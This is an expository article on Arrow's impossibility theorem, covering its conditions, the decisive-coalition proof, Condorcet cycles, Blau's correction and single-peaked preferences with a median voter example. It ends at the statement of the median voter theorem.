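# Arrow's impossibility theorem and single-peaked preferences: combining many rankings into one

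## Combining rankings: the terms and the problem

Social choice theory, a branch of economics and political science, studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into a collective decision. Its best-known result is Arrow's impossibility theorem, which the American economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. The theorem concerns procedures that combine every member's ranking of a set of options into one ranking for the group. Arrow listed a few modest conditions for such a procedure and proved that, with three or more options, no procedure meets them all.

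One of the conditions is that the procedure must work for any combination of rankings. Often people's rankings have a structure that rules out the combinations that make the conditions conflict. The other conditions can then be compatible, and majority voting may satisfy them. The most famous such structure is single-peakedness, which roughly means that the options can be placed on one line, the same for everyone, so that each person likes options less the farther they are in either direction from their favourite.

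The problem arises in elections, on hiring committees and among shareholders who disagree about an investment. It also arises when a company trains an AI system on many people's judgements of its answers.

### A panel of three

Suppose a three-person grant panel is ranking three proposals, a, b and c. The proposals are the *alternatives*. Each member's *ranking* orders them from best to worst, without ties; "abc" means a first, b second, c last. A *profile* is a list of rankings, one for each person. An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns a profile into one group ranking (Arrow's term was "social welfare function").

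Three alternatives allow six rankings, so three people can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. The *domain* of a rule is the set of rankings or profiles it has to handle. The panel chooses a rule before seeing the ballots, so the domain may include every possibility, or fewer if the panel already knows something about its members' preferences. Arrow wanted a procedure that would work whatever people's preferences turned out to be, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains.

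If the three members submit abc, bca and cba, each proposal gets one first choice, so counting first choices produces no winner. Even when this method produces a winner, a majority may prefer another option. In an example from Quanta Magazine's *How Voting Is Like a Klein Bottle* (2026), Alice wins with 35% of the vote, against 34% for Bob and 31% for Carol. But if Carol's supporters all prefer Bob to Alice, 65% of the electorate would rather have Bob than Alice.

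The natural remedy is to compare the alternatives two at a time. On the panel, b beats a by two votes to one, b beats c by two to one, and c beats a by two to one. These results form the *majority relation*, which puts b above c and c above a. Here the relation is *transitive*, meaning that whenever x is above y and y is above z, x is also above z. Proposal b is the *Condorcet winner*, the alternative that beats every other one in a two-way majority vote.

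Suppose the third member swaps the bottom two proposals, changing cba to cab, while the other members' rankings stay the same. The votes are now as follows.

| Vote | Person 1 (abc) | Person 2 (bca) | Person 3 (cab) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | a | b | a | a wins 2–1 |
| b against c | b | b | c | b wins 2–1 |
| c against a | a | c | c | c wins 2–1 |

So a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, even though each member's own ranking is consistent. This is a *Condorcet cycle*. There is no Condorcet winner, because each proposal loses to one of the others, and no group ranking agrees with all three votes.

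When there is a cycle, the chair can pick the result by picking the order of the votes. Suppose the chair holds one vote between two proposals and then puts the winner up against the third. If a meets b first, c wins in the end. If b meets c first, a wins, and if c meets a first, b wins. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Arrow thought the same pattern was visible in Congress, which had recently considered federal aid to public schools only, aid to both public and parochial schools, and no aid.

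Only 12 of the 216 profiles produce a cycle. In six of them, the three people hold the rankings abc, bca and cab, one each, and in the other six they hold the reversed rankings cba, acb and bac, again one each. A rule for the full domain must still give a result for those twelve.

### What a ranking leaves out

A ranking gives the order of someone's preferences but not their strength. The member who writes abc may think a and b are almost equally good and c is hopeless, or may love a and be nearly indifferent between b and c, but the ballot is the same in both cases. In the vote between a and b above, a would still win 2–1 even if persons 1 and 3 only slightly preferred a and person 2 considered it a disaster.

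Arrow deliberately left out the strength of preferences. Even if we could measure how strongly each person feels, he argued, there would be no meaningful way to add one person's feelings to another's. On this view, nobody can say how much more strongly person 2 must prefer b to outweigh the two people who prefer a. Many have rejected this view, but the theorem is about procedures that use only rankings. Arrow's 1950 paper restates the result as holding if we exclude comparisons of utility (a numerical measure of how well off or satisfied someone is) between people. Procedures that collect scores or grades use different information.

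### Arrow's conditions

Earlier writers had mostly studied the properties of particular voting methods. Arrow instead wrote down properties that a rule ought to have and asked which rules have them. The modern version of the theorem uses five conditions.

*Unrestricted domain* means that the rule must return an answer for every logically possible profile. A group whose rule fails this test may collect its ballots and find that it has no result. But not every group needs a rule this general. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people dividing a pie are all known to care only about the size of their own slice, so their rule doesn't need to handle a member who would prefer a smaller one. Arrow accepted this point from the start, and in 1950 he required only that a rule handle the rankings that could actually arise.

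The answer must also be a *complete and transitive group ranking*. Complete means that the group ranks one of any two alternatives above the other or declares a tie. Transitive means that if the group ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C. Without such a ranking, the outcome can depend on the order of voting, as it did with the panel's chair. The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow was applying to groups a standard of consistency that belongs to individuals. Arrow later defended transitivity on grounds close to the chair example, arguing that it keeps the final choice from depending on the path the group took to reach it.

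*Weak Pareto* requires the group to rank x above y if everyone in it does. Without this condition, the group can end up with y even when x was available and every member preferred it. The condition doesn't apply if even one member disagrees or is indifferent.

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives*, or IIA, is harder to grasp and much more disputed. It requires the group's order of x and y to depend only on how each person orders x and y. Arrow illustrated it with a club that gives four points for a first place, three for a second, two for a third and one for a fourth. This is a form of the Borda count, which orders alternatives by total points. Two members rank the candidates xyzw and the third ranks them zwxy, so x wins with 10 points to 8 for z. If y, whom all three members place below x, is removed and the remaining candidates are scored 3, 2 and 1, x and z tie on 7.

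Strictly speaking, removing a candidate does not test IIA, because everybody's preferences stay the same and only the list of candidates changes. The example does test IIA if y stays in the race, with the original point scale, and the first two members move y to the bottom of their rankings, where the third already has it. Each member still ranks x and z in the same order, yet the two now tie on 10 points each.

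A group that gives up IIA therefore accepts that its ranking of two alternatives may depend on members' opinions of a third. Members may then see an advantage in misreporting where they rank the third. But the word "irrelevant" is misleading. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued that defenders of the condition use the word in two different senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his point with the American presidential election of 2000, in which George W. Bush, Al Gore and Ralph Nader all stood. IIA makes voters' opinions of Nader irrelevant to the group's ranking of Gore and Bush, although Nader was on the ballot. The encyclopedia also notes that people have written little to justify a condition so important to the theorem.

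*Non-dictatorship* excludes a rule with a *dictator*, a person whose every strict preference becomes the group's. This must hold for every profile in the domain, so being on the winning side in one profile does not make someone a dictator. Under a dictator, other people's views count only where the dictator is indifferent. On a small domain, however, the definition can fit someone who only copies others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a three-person committee that votes by majority, where one member, Zelig, always adopts the ranking of whoever sits nearest. Two of the three rankings are then always the same, so Zelig always wins and is a dictator by the definition.

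For the exact statements, let X be the set of alternatives and number the people 1 to n. Individual rankings may now contain ties, so three alternatives can be ranked in 13 ways instead of 6, and three people ranking them can produce 2,197 profiles instead of 216. Write x ≿ᵢ y if person i ranks x at least as high as y, and x ≻ᵢ y if person i ranks x strictly higher. The same signs without a subscript stand for the group's order under the rule.

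| Condition | Exact statement | A rule that breaks this condition and meets the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule gives a result for every list of n complete and transitive rankings of X. | Majority voting, on a suitably restricted domain |
| Complete and transitive group ranking | For every profile and all x, y and z: x ≿ y or y ≿ x; and if x ≿ y and y ≿ z, then x ≿ z. | Majority voting, on every profile |
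| Weak Pareto | For every profile and all x and y: if x ≻ᵢ y for every person i, then x ≻ y. | A fixed order that ignores everyone |
| IIA | For all x and y: if each person orders x and y the same way in two profiles, the group orders x and y the same way in both. | Borda count |
| Non-dictatorship | There is no person d such that, for every profile and all x and y, x ≻d y implies x ≻ y. | Copying person 1's ranking |

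Arrow's theorem is that, with at least three alternatives, no rule meets all five conditions. With only two, majority voting meets them all. The right-hand column, taken mostly from the lecture notes *Salvaging Majority Rule* (Starr and Kravitz 2009), shows that if any one condition is dropped, some rule satisfies the other four. Some of these rules are unattractive, such as letting a king decide or fixing the order in the constitution. Majority voting appears twice in the column. It always satisfies weak Pareto and IIA, and its only failing is that it can produce cycles, so a group that can exclude cycles in advance has good reason to use it.

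### How the problem came to light

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, described the cycle in 1785. In 1948, the Scottish economist Duncan Black published the result that single-peaked preferences prevent such cycles. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, credit Arrow with finding this result independently.

In *An Interview with Kenneth J. Arrow* (Kelly, 1987), Arrow recalled that he first ran into the cycle while working out how shareholders with different expectations might vote on a firm's investments, and that he thought it a nuisance. Later, over lunch at the Cowles Commission, an economics research group in Chicago, he sketched how voters might rank parties from left to right, and within a day or two he had proved a result about majorities. About a month afterwards, he found Black's paper in the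 *Journal of Political Economy*.

In the summer of 1948 Arrow was at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. The philosopher Olaf Helmer asked him how game theory could treat a country as if it had the preferences of one person. Arrow tried majority voting, which he already knew would fail, then looked for a better method and proved that none existed. He published the theorem in his 1950 paper and at book length in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951). The 1950 version had two other conditions in place of weak Pareto. An alternative must never do worse because people rank it higher, and society's ranking of two alternatives must never be fixed in advance. Arrow derived weak Pareto from these two conditions and IIA.

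Black and Arrow fell into a bitter dispute over priority, although the date of Black's publication is not in doubt. Igersheim (2025), in *Duncan Black and group decision-making*, reconstructs the dispute from archives in Glasgow, Stanford and Chicago. In an abstract for the University of Lausanne, Igersheim calls Arrow's recollection of how he reached the single-peakedness result rather vague.

Before counting the ballots, anyone combining rankings has to establish what they know about the rankings, from the nature of the alternatives or from the ballots, and then choose a rule that is sound for rankings of that kind. If they know nothing about the rankings, Arrow's theorem applies in full, and they must decide which of its other conditions to give up.

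## Arrow's theorem and its proof

Arrow's theorem applies to any finite group of two or more people ranking three or more alternatives. No aggregation rule for such a group can always return a complete and transitive group ranking and also satisfy unrestricted domain, weak Pareto, IIA and non-dictatorship. Equivalently, a rule that meets all the other conditions must have a dictator, and this form is easier to prove.

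The proof below assumes that nobody's ranking contains ties, although the group's ranking may. It closely follows Arrow's argument from the 1963 edition of his book, which *Arrow's impossibility result* (Gaertner, 2009) sets out step by step. The argument is about which sets of people can impose their preference on the group. Weak Pareto gives this power to everyone acting together. Some smaller set must then have it too, and then a smaller one still, until only one person is left.

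### Decisive coalitions

A *coalition* is any set of people in the group, and it may have just one member. Take two alternatives, x and y.

- A coalition is *decisive* for x over y if the group ranks x above y whenever every member of the coalition does, whatever everyone else thinks.
- A coalition is *almost decisive* for x over y if the group ranks x above y whenever every member of the coalition does and everyone outside it ranks y above x.

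Under majority voting, any two of the grant panel's three members are together decisive for every pair. A dictator is a single member who is decisive for every pair.

Being almost decisive is weaker than being decisive, because it covers only the case where everyone outside the coalition opposes it. None of the five conditions directly forbids the strange case in which a coalition wins when all outsiders oppose it but loses when some of them switch to its side, so the proof has to rule this out.

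One profile is enough to show that a coalition is almost decisive for x over y. Suppose that in some profile the coalition's members all rank x above y, everyone else ranks y above x, and the group ranks x above y. By IIA, the group must also rank x above y in every other profile with the same split.

### Spreading from one pair to all pairs

Suppose a coalition G is almost decisive for x over y, and let a be any third alternative. Consider this profile.

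| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Members of G | x first, then y, then a |
| Everyone else | y above both x and a, with x and a in either order |

If there are more than three alternatives, everyone puts the others below these three. The group's ranking then follows in a few steps.

| Inference | Reason |
|---|---|
| The rule returns a group ranking for this profile. | Unrestricted domain |
| The group ranks x above y. | G is almost decisive for x over y |
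| The group ranks y above a. | Weak Pareto, since everyone does |
| The group ranks x above a. | Transitivity |
| The group ranks x above a in every profile where all members of G do. | IIA |

The last inference works because the earlier ones did not use the outsiders' order of x and a, so the group would rank x above a whatever that order was. By IIA, the group's order of x and a depends only on how individuals order those two alternatives, so the rest of the profile doesn't matter. G is therefore decisive for x over a.

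In a second profile, the members of G rank a first, then x, then y, and everyone else ranks both a and y above x. The collective ranking places a above x by weak Pareto and x above y because G is almost decisive, so it places a above y. Since the others can rank a and y in either order, G is decisive for a over y.

The first profile replaces the lower alternative of a pair with a new one, and the second replaces the upper one. Applying them in turn gives the following chain:

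x over y → x over a → y over a → y over x → a over x → a over y → x over y

The chain passes through all six ordered pairs of x, y and a, and returns to x over y, for which G was at first only almost decisive and is now decisive. Decisiveness extends to two further alternatives, u and v, by going from x over y to x over v and then to u over v. So a coalition that is almost decisive for one pair is decisive for every pair. Gaertner calls this contagion, and the economist Amartya Sen calls it field expansion.

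This already rules out some sensible arrangements. A club might want its treasurer to choose between two budgets and its secretary to choose between two venues, with all the options on one list. No rule that meets the four conditions allows this, because a treasurer who is decisive for one budget over another is also decisive for the venues.

### Shrinking to one person

Now let G be a decisive coalition with at least two members. Split G into any two nonempty parts and consider this profile.

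| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| First part of G | xyz |
| Second part of G | yzx |
| Everyone outside G | zxy |

Every member of G ranks y above z, so the group's ranking also places y above z. This ranking is complete, so it also orders x and z, and there are two cases.

- **The group ranks x above z.** Only the first part of G ranks x above z, and everyone else ranks z above x. By IIA, the first part is almost decisive for x over z.
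- **The group ranks z at least as high as x.** It also ranks y above z, so by transitivity it ranks y above x. Only the second part of G ranks y above x, and everyone else ranks x above y. By IIA, the second part is almost decisive for y over x.

In both cases, one part of G is almost decisive for some pair, so by the spreading step that part is decisive for every pair. Any decisive coalition of two or more people therefore contains a smaller decisive coalition.

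The whole group is decisive by weak Pareto, so the shrinking can start there. If each split is as even as possible, a group of 1,000 shrinks to one person after at most ten rounds. That person is decisive for every pair and is therefore a dictator, which completes the proof.

The proof shows that any rule meeting the other four conditions is already a dictatorship, however complicated its description. Ties in people's own rankings make little difference. The inferences in the spreading step still hold if the outsiders are indifferent between x and a.

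Most other proofs look for a *pivotal* person instead (D'Antoni 2024, *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*). In Gaertner's version, everyone starts with a at the top and b at the bottom. Then b moves to the top of each person's ranking in turn. By weak Pareto, the group ranks a above b at the start and b above a at the end, so someone's change must be the first to put b ahead of a. A series of further profiles, linked by IIA, shows that this person is the dictator.

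### The profile that the proof needs

The shrinking step uses the profile that produced the cycle on the grant panel, often called the Condorcet profile, with coalitions in place of individual members. If the rule does not have to cover this profile, the shrinking step may be impossible.

Under majority voting on the panel, any two members form a decisive coalition. The shrinking step would split such a pair and use the Condorcet profile to conclude that one of the two is decisive alone. If that profile cannot arise, this argument cannot be made, and the smallest decisive coalitions can still have two members.

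If the panel can exclude the 12 profiles that produce a cycle, which make up under 6% of the total, majority voting on the other 204 satisfies all of Arrow's other conditions.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, typical proofs of theorems like Arrow's need a domain in which people may rank at least one set of three alternatives in any combination of ways. With three or more people, such a domain always contains a Condorcet profile, which makes majority voting cycle. Single-peaked preferences exclude this profile. If three alternatives lie along an axis, nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one last. In the Condorcet profile, each alternative is ranked last by somebody, so no ordering of the three along an axis makes everyone's preferences single-peaked. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, suggests that readers check this for themselves.

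Excluding the Condorcet profile blocks this argument, but it does not guarantee that a good rule exists. Two people cannot produce that profile, since it takes three different rankings, and the theorem still holds for them. Arrow wrote out only the two-person case in 1950, although he stated the result for groups of any size. He first showed that if two people disagree about a pair, the conditions force the group to declare a tie. Suppose one person ranks three options xyz and the other ranks them zxy. Both rank x above y, so the group must too. They disagree about x and z, and about y and z, so the group must tie z with both x and y. A transitive ranking would then have to tie x with y, which contradicts the group's ranking of x above y.

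In larger groups, cycles also occur when the three rankings of the Condorcet profile appear alongside others. D'Antoni gives a seven-person example in which three people submit yzx, two submit xzy, one submits zxy and one submits xyz. Under majority voting, x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each by four votes to three.

### Why every condition is necessary

Each rule listed earlier with Arrow's conditions violates only one condition. The table below shows where the proof fails for each rule.

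| Rule | Condition it breaks | Where the proof fails |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting, on every profile | Transitive group ranking | In the shrinking step, the group ranks y above z and z above x, yet it ranks x above y. |
| Borda count | IIA | A coalition may get x above y in one profile and fail in another where everyone orders x and y as before. |
| A fixed ranking | Weak Pareto | The whole group is not decisive for every pair, so the shrinking has no starting point. |
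| Copying person 1's ranking | Non-dictatorship | It doesn't fail. The shrinking ends with person 1. |
| Majority voting, on the panel's 204 profiles without a cycle | Unrestricted domain | The profile for the shrinking step is missing. |

Giving up weak Pareto gains very little. Gaertner describes a rule under which society always prefers the opposite of what one eccentric member prefers. This rule violates weak Pareto whenever the eccentric agrees with everyone else, and it still depends on a single person, as a dictatorship does.

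Mossel (2009), in *Arrow's Impossibility Without Unanimity*, worked out every rule that satisfies transitivity and IIA when neither the individual rankings nor the group's contain ties. Each rule divides the alternatives into blocks and orders the blocks the same way regardless of people's preferences. Within a block of three or more alternatives, the group's ranking is either one person's ranking or its reverse. Only a block of two can be ordered by a vote that counts more than one person's preference. The fixed ranking in the table is the case where every block contains one alternative.

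### Two alternatives

With only two alternatives, majority voting meets all five conditions. A cycle needs at least three alternatives, and IIA has no effect because there is no third alternative to ignore. The proof also fails at its first step, because extending a coalition's power requires a third alternative, a.

There is also a strong positive result for this case. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority voting is the only rule for two alternatives that always gives an answer (possibly a tie) and has three further properties:

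- *Anonymity*: the result depends on how many people support each alternative, and not on who they are.
- *Neutrality*: if everyone swaps x and y, the result swaps too.
- *Positive responsiveness*: if the group is tied or prefers x, and one person then moves towards x while nobody else changes, the group prefers x.

Anonymity means that only the number of voters who prefer each alternative matters. If equal numbers prefer x and y, swapping the two alternatives leaves the numbers unchanged, so neutrality requires a tie. Positive responsiveness means that one extra supporter for x then breaks the tie in x's favour, and more supporters keep x ahead. The same holds for y.

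May's conditions exclude some rules that satisfy Arrow's. For example, a group of nine might declare a tie unless at least six people agree. If the vote is five to four for y and one person switches to x, the result is still a tie, so the rule violates May's condition of positive responsiveness.

May's theorem makes a strong case for majority voting on any single pair.

### Infinitely many people

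The theorem requires a finite group because the decisive coalition has to shrink to a single person, and an infinite coalition can shrink forever without doing so. If the people are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, for example, the decisive coalition might shrink to the even numbers, then to the multiples of four, then to the multiples of eight, and remain infinite each time.

Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that some rules for infinite groups meet all of Arrow's conditions. Such a rule starts from a collection of coalitions that count as "large". The whole group is large, and so is any coalition that contains a large one. The overlap of any two large coalitions is also large. Of any coalition and its complement (everyone outside it), exactly one is large. No single person forms a large coalition. Mathematicians call this kind of collection a non-principal ultrafilter.

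If nobody's ranking contains ties, the group ranks x above y when the people who rank x above y form a large coalition. This rule is transitive because, if one large coalition ranks x above y and another ranks y above z, the people in both coalitions rank x above z and also form a large coalition. The rule satisfies IIA because the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks those two. It satisfies weak Pareto because the whole group is a large coalition, and it has no dictator because no single person is a large coalition.

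This doesn't help a real electorate, which is finite. The rule is also impossible to use, because nobody can write out a suitable collection of large coalitions explicitly. Proving that such collections exist requires a form of the axiom of choice. The rule doesn't share power widely either. Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann showed in 1972 that when the population is a continuum, in which each person has zero weight, some decisive coalitions make up an arbitrarily small share of it.

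### Blau's correction

In his 1951 book, Arrow assumed only that there was at least one set of three alternatives that people might rank in any combination, because he wanted the theorem to cover cases like the division of a pie. In 1957 the mathematician Julian Blau showed that this assumption was too weak and that the theorem as stated was false.

An example shows the gap. Suppose a council is ranking three sites for a school and two designs for a bridge. The members always agree on whether the school or the bridge matters more, so either they all rank every site above both designs or they all do the reverse. Otherwise they may rank the sites, and the designs, in any way. The council could use this rule:

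- The school options go above or below the bridge options, as everyone agrees.
- The order of the three sites copies the ranking of the head of education.
- A majority vote settles the order of the two designs.

The members can rank the three sites in any combination, so Arrow's original domain condition is satisfied. The group ranking is transitive, and the rule satisfies weak Pareto and IIA. But the head of education has no special say over the bridge, so there is no dictator over the whole list. The proof's argument extends the head of education's power across the sites but not to the bridge designs, because the profiles needed for that step cannot arise.

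Blau repaired the theorem by requiring the rule to handle every logically possible profile, and Arrow adopted this condition in the 1963 edition. Some doubted that the original mistake was serious. In *A Note on the General Possibility Theorem of the Social Welfare Function*, Murakami (1961) accepted Blau's criticism but objected that the repaired theorem rested on far stronger assumptions and so lost much of its practical significance. The council example gives this view some support, since even there one person dictates the order of the sites.

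Later versions of the theorem need less than Blau's condition. For example, it is enough that people might rank every set of three alternatives in any combination, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the free triple property. This is enough because each step of the proof uses only three alternatives at a time. So to escape the theorem, a group has to know something about how people rank particular sets of three, not merely that certain rankings of the full list never occur.

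### Arrow's theorem as a generalisation of Condorcet's paradox

Textbooks often describe Arrow's theorem as extending Condorcet's discovery about majority voting to other rules. The usual proofs end with a dictator rather than a cycle, but D'Antoni's proof makes the connection explicit. For any rule that compares alternatives two at a time, satisfies weak Pareto and has no dictator, D'Antoni shows how to find a profile on which the rule's results contradict each other.

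The case of three people and three alternatives, without ties, can be checked completely, even though there are more than 10¹⁶⁸ ways to assign one of the six rankings to each of the 216 profiles. IIA means that a rule must decide each pair separately. D'Antoni then shows that, given weak Pareto, the results can always be transitive only if the rule treats every pair the same way. When all three people agree on a pair, weak Pareto decides the result. Otherwise one person disagrees with the other two, and the rule only has to specify, for each person, whether that person wins when alone. This leaves 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 candidate rules.

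| Who wins when alone against the other two | What the rule amounts to | A profile that produces a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Majority voting | abc, bca, cab |
| Everybody | The minority wins unless all agree | abc, bca, cab |
| One person only (three rules) | That person is a dictator | None |
| Two people only (three rules) | The third person loses unless all agree | bca, cab, cba, if persons 1 and 2 win when alone |

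In the last profile, the group ranking puts a above b, as only person 2 does, and b above c, as only person 1 does. Everyone ranks c above a, so the result is a cycle. Majority voting returns the ranking cba on this profile. Different rules can fail on different profiles, and only the three dictatorships never fail.

The number of candidates grows quickly, to 128 for four people, 32,768 for five and more than two billion for six, so checking each one becomes impractical. D'Antoni's general argument starts with a smallest coalition that can win on a pair against everyone else. If it has more than one member, it can be split into two parts. Suppose one part submits xyz, the other zxy, and everyone else yzx. The whole coalition ranks x above y and wins, so x finishes above y. Only the second part ranks z above y, and it loses because it is smaller than the smallest winning coalition, so y finishes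 above z. Only the first part ranks x above z, and it loses for the same reason, so z finishes above x, completing a cycle. If the smallest winning coalition has only one member, and that person is not a dictator, a profile like the one in the last row of the table produces the cycle.

This is the Condorcet profile again. In the shrinking step, we assume that the group's ranking is transitive and conclude that part of the coalition must be decisive, whereas D'Antoni assumes that no part can win and concludes that the ranking is not transitive.

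D'Antoni's proof covers rankings without ties. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, extend it to rankings with ties and strengthen the conclusion. With four or more alternatives, there can be a clear winner despite a cycle among three of them, because a fourth may beat them all. Livson and Prokopenko prove that every non-dictatorial rule with unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and IIA has a profile whose cycle runs through all the alternatives. For majority voting with three people and four alternatives, their construction gives the rankings abcd, dacb and bcda. Then a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a, each by two votes to one, so there is no winner.

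These results establish that a troublesome profile exists for each rule. They do not show how often people's real preferences produce one.

### A restatement in terms of surfaces

In *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox*, Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko (2026) restate the theorem in terms of topology, the study of properties that shapes keep when they are stretched or bent. They start from a construction by Yuliy Baryshnikov that has a triangle for each of the six rankings of a, b and c. Each corner of a triangle stands for one of the three comparisons in its ranking, so the corners for abc are "a over b", "b over c" and "a over c". Two triangles share a side if their rankings agree on two of the three comparisons, as abc and acb do.

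The six triangles join to form a closed band with two edges. The labels along one edge are "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a", which make a cycle. The labels along the other edge make the reverse cycle.

If preferences must be transitive, both cycles are contradictions, because each implies that a is above b and that b is above a, and likewise for the other pairs. Livson and colleagues therefore treat the two cycles as the same object and glue the two edges together. Because the cycles run in opposite directions, the gluing requires a twist, which produces a Klein bottle, a closed surface with no distinct inside and outside. Quanta Magazine featured this surface in its account of the work.

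To restate Arrow's theorem, Livson and colleagues use a slightly different surface. They add a triangle for each of the two cycles, which fills in the edges of the band, and then glue the two triangles together with a twist. This gives the real projective plane, which is also one-sided. They assign the original two-sided band to any rule that always returns a proper ranking, and the projective plane to any rule that returns a cycle for at least one profile. A rule that satisfies weak Pareto and IIA then has no dictator exactly when its surface is one-sided.

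Livson and colleagues describe this as a reformulation of Arrow's theorem, not an independent proof. They define the surfaces so that a rule's surface is one-sided exactly when the rule sometimes produces a cycle. They rely on earlier results by D'Antoni and by Livson and Prokopenko to show that every non-dictatorial rule sometimes produces one. Baryshnikov, by contrast, used topology in 1993 to prove the theorem itself.

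## Majority rule when preferences are single-peaked

A group can safely use majority voting if it can rule out Condorcet cycles in advance. The best-known condition that rules them out is that the alternatives lie along a line and each person's ranking falls steadily on either side of their favorite.

Suppose five council members must choose a tax rate of 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 per cent. They rank the rates as follows, from best to worst.

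| Person | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10-20-30-40-50 |
| 2 | 20-10-30-40-50 |
| 3 | 30-20-40-10-50 |
| 4 | 40-50-30-20-10 |
| 5 | 50-40-30-20-10 |

Each person has a favourite rate, and likes the others less the further they lie above it or below it.

### The definition

An *axis* is a left-to-right arrangement of the alternatives, the same for everyone, here 10, 20, 30, 40, 50. A person's *peak* is their favourite alternative. A ranking is *single-peaked* on an axis if, of any two alternatives on the same side of the peak, the person prefers the one nearer to it. A profile is single-peaked if all its rankings are single-peaked on the same axis. The name comes from plotting how much a person likes each alternative along the axis, which gives a curve with one peak that falls away on both sides.

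A single-peaked ranking can put two alternatives on opposite sides of the peak in either order. Person 2, whose peak is 20, must prefer 30 to 40 and 40 to 50, but may put 10 anywhere below 20. Someone with the same peak who disliked low taxes could submit 20-30-40-50-10, which is also single-peaked. The definition uses only the order of the alternatives along the axis, not the distances between them, so the same patterns of ranking would be single-peaked if the five rates were 1, 2, 3, 40 and 99 per cent.

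Two equivalent conditions are often easier to use:

- *No valley.* Of any three alternatives, nobody ranks the one in the middle of the axis below both of the others.
- *Unbroken stretches.* A person's top two alternatives are next to each other on the axis, and their top three, top four and so on also form a stretch without gaps.

Adding Person 3's choices in order of preference gives the stretches 30, 20 to 30, 20 to 40, 10 to 40, and finally the whole axis. The ranking 30-10-20-40-50 violates both conditions. Its top two rates, 30 and 10, leave a gap at 20, and 20 ranks below the rates on either side of it.

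Elkind and colleagues prove the equivalence by showing that each condition implies the next. Suppose a ranking is single-peaked but has a valley at b, meaning that b lies between a and c and ranks below both. Since b is not the peak, the peak lies on one side of it, say a's side. Then b is between the peak and c, so the person prefers b to c, which contradicts the valley. Next, suppose a ranking has no valley. The person's top choices can't have a gap, because the missing alternative would rank below alternatives on both sides of it, forming a valley. Finally, suppose the top choices always form an unbroken stretch, and b lies between the peak and a. The stretch consisting of a and everything ranked above it includes the peak, so it also includes b. The person therefore prefers b to a, as the definition of single-peaked requires.

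To find out whether a ranking has a valley, we only need to check sets of three neighbouring alternatives on the axis. Suppose a ranking has a valley at b, between a and c, and another alternative d lies between a and b. If the person prefers d to b, then d, b and c form a narrower valley. If they prefer b to d, then a, d and b form a narrower valley, with d at the bottom. Repeating this step on either side of the lowest alternative leads to a valley of three neighbours. With ten alternatives, this means checking eight sets of three instead of 120.

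### How many rankings are single-peaked

Only an alternative at one end of the axis can come last in a single-peaked ranking, because an alternative that lies between two others is never ranked below both. That leaves two choices for last place. Once we remove the last alternative, there are again two choices for the place above it, and so on until one alternative remains. With m alternatives, 2^(m−1) of the m! possible rankings are therefore single-peaked on a given axis.

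| Alternatives | All rankings | Single-peaked on a given axis | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 33% |
| 5 | 120 | 16 | 13% |
| 7 | 5,040 | 64 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 512 | 0.014% |

Feld and Grofman point out in *Partial single peakedness* that, with shares like these, requiring even most people's rankings to be single-peaked on a given axis is a very strong condition. All five council members must have one of the 16 permitted rankings, and only about one in 24,000 possible profiles meets this requirement.

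These figures assume that the axis is fixed before anyone votes. *Arrow on domain conditions* (Barberà, Berga and Moreno, 2019) distinguishes this case from a looser one, in which every profile must be single-peaked on some axis but the axis can differ between profiles. For the grant panel of three people and three proposals, 64 of the 216 profiles are single-peaked if b has to be in the middle, and 168 are if any proposal may be in the middle. Majority voting avoids a cycle on 204 profiles, so single-peakedness is sufficient for a consistent result but not necessary.

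### The ten votes

With five rates, the council can hold ten two-way votes.

| Vote | Supporters of the lower rate | Supporters of the higher rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 against 20 | 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 20 wins 4–1 |
| 10 against 30 | 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 30 wins 3–2 |
| 10 against 40 | 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 40 wins 3–2 |
| 10 against 50 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 10 wins 3–2 |
| 20 against 30 | 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 30 wins 3–2 |
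| 20 against 40 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 20 wins 3–2 |
| 20 against 50 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 20 wins 3–2 |
| 30 against 40 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 30 wins 3–2 |
| 30 against 50 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 30 wins 3–2 |
| 40 against 50 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 40 wins 4–1 |

The 30% rate wins all four of its pairwise votes, 20% wins three, 40% wins two, 10% wins one and 50% wins none. The group's order is therefore 30-20-40-10-50, and all ten results agree with it. The winner, 30%, is also the middle of the five peaks.

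The council's chair cannot change the winner by reordering the votes, as the grant panel's chair could, because 30 beats every other rate in a two-way vote. A knockout of four votes is enough to find it. If the members know that their preferences are single-peaked, they can skip the two-way votes and instead ask each person for their favourite rate and take the middle answer.

### The median voter theorem

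The council's result is an instance of Black's best-known theorem. If an odd number of people, n, are lined up in order of their peaks, with those who share a peak in any order, the person in position (n + 1)/2 is the *median voter*. By the theorem, the median voter's peak is the Condorcet winner.

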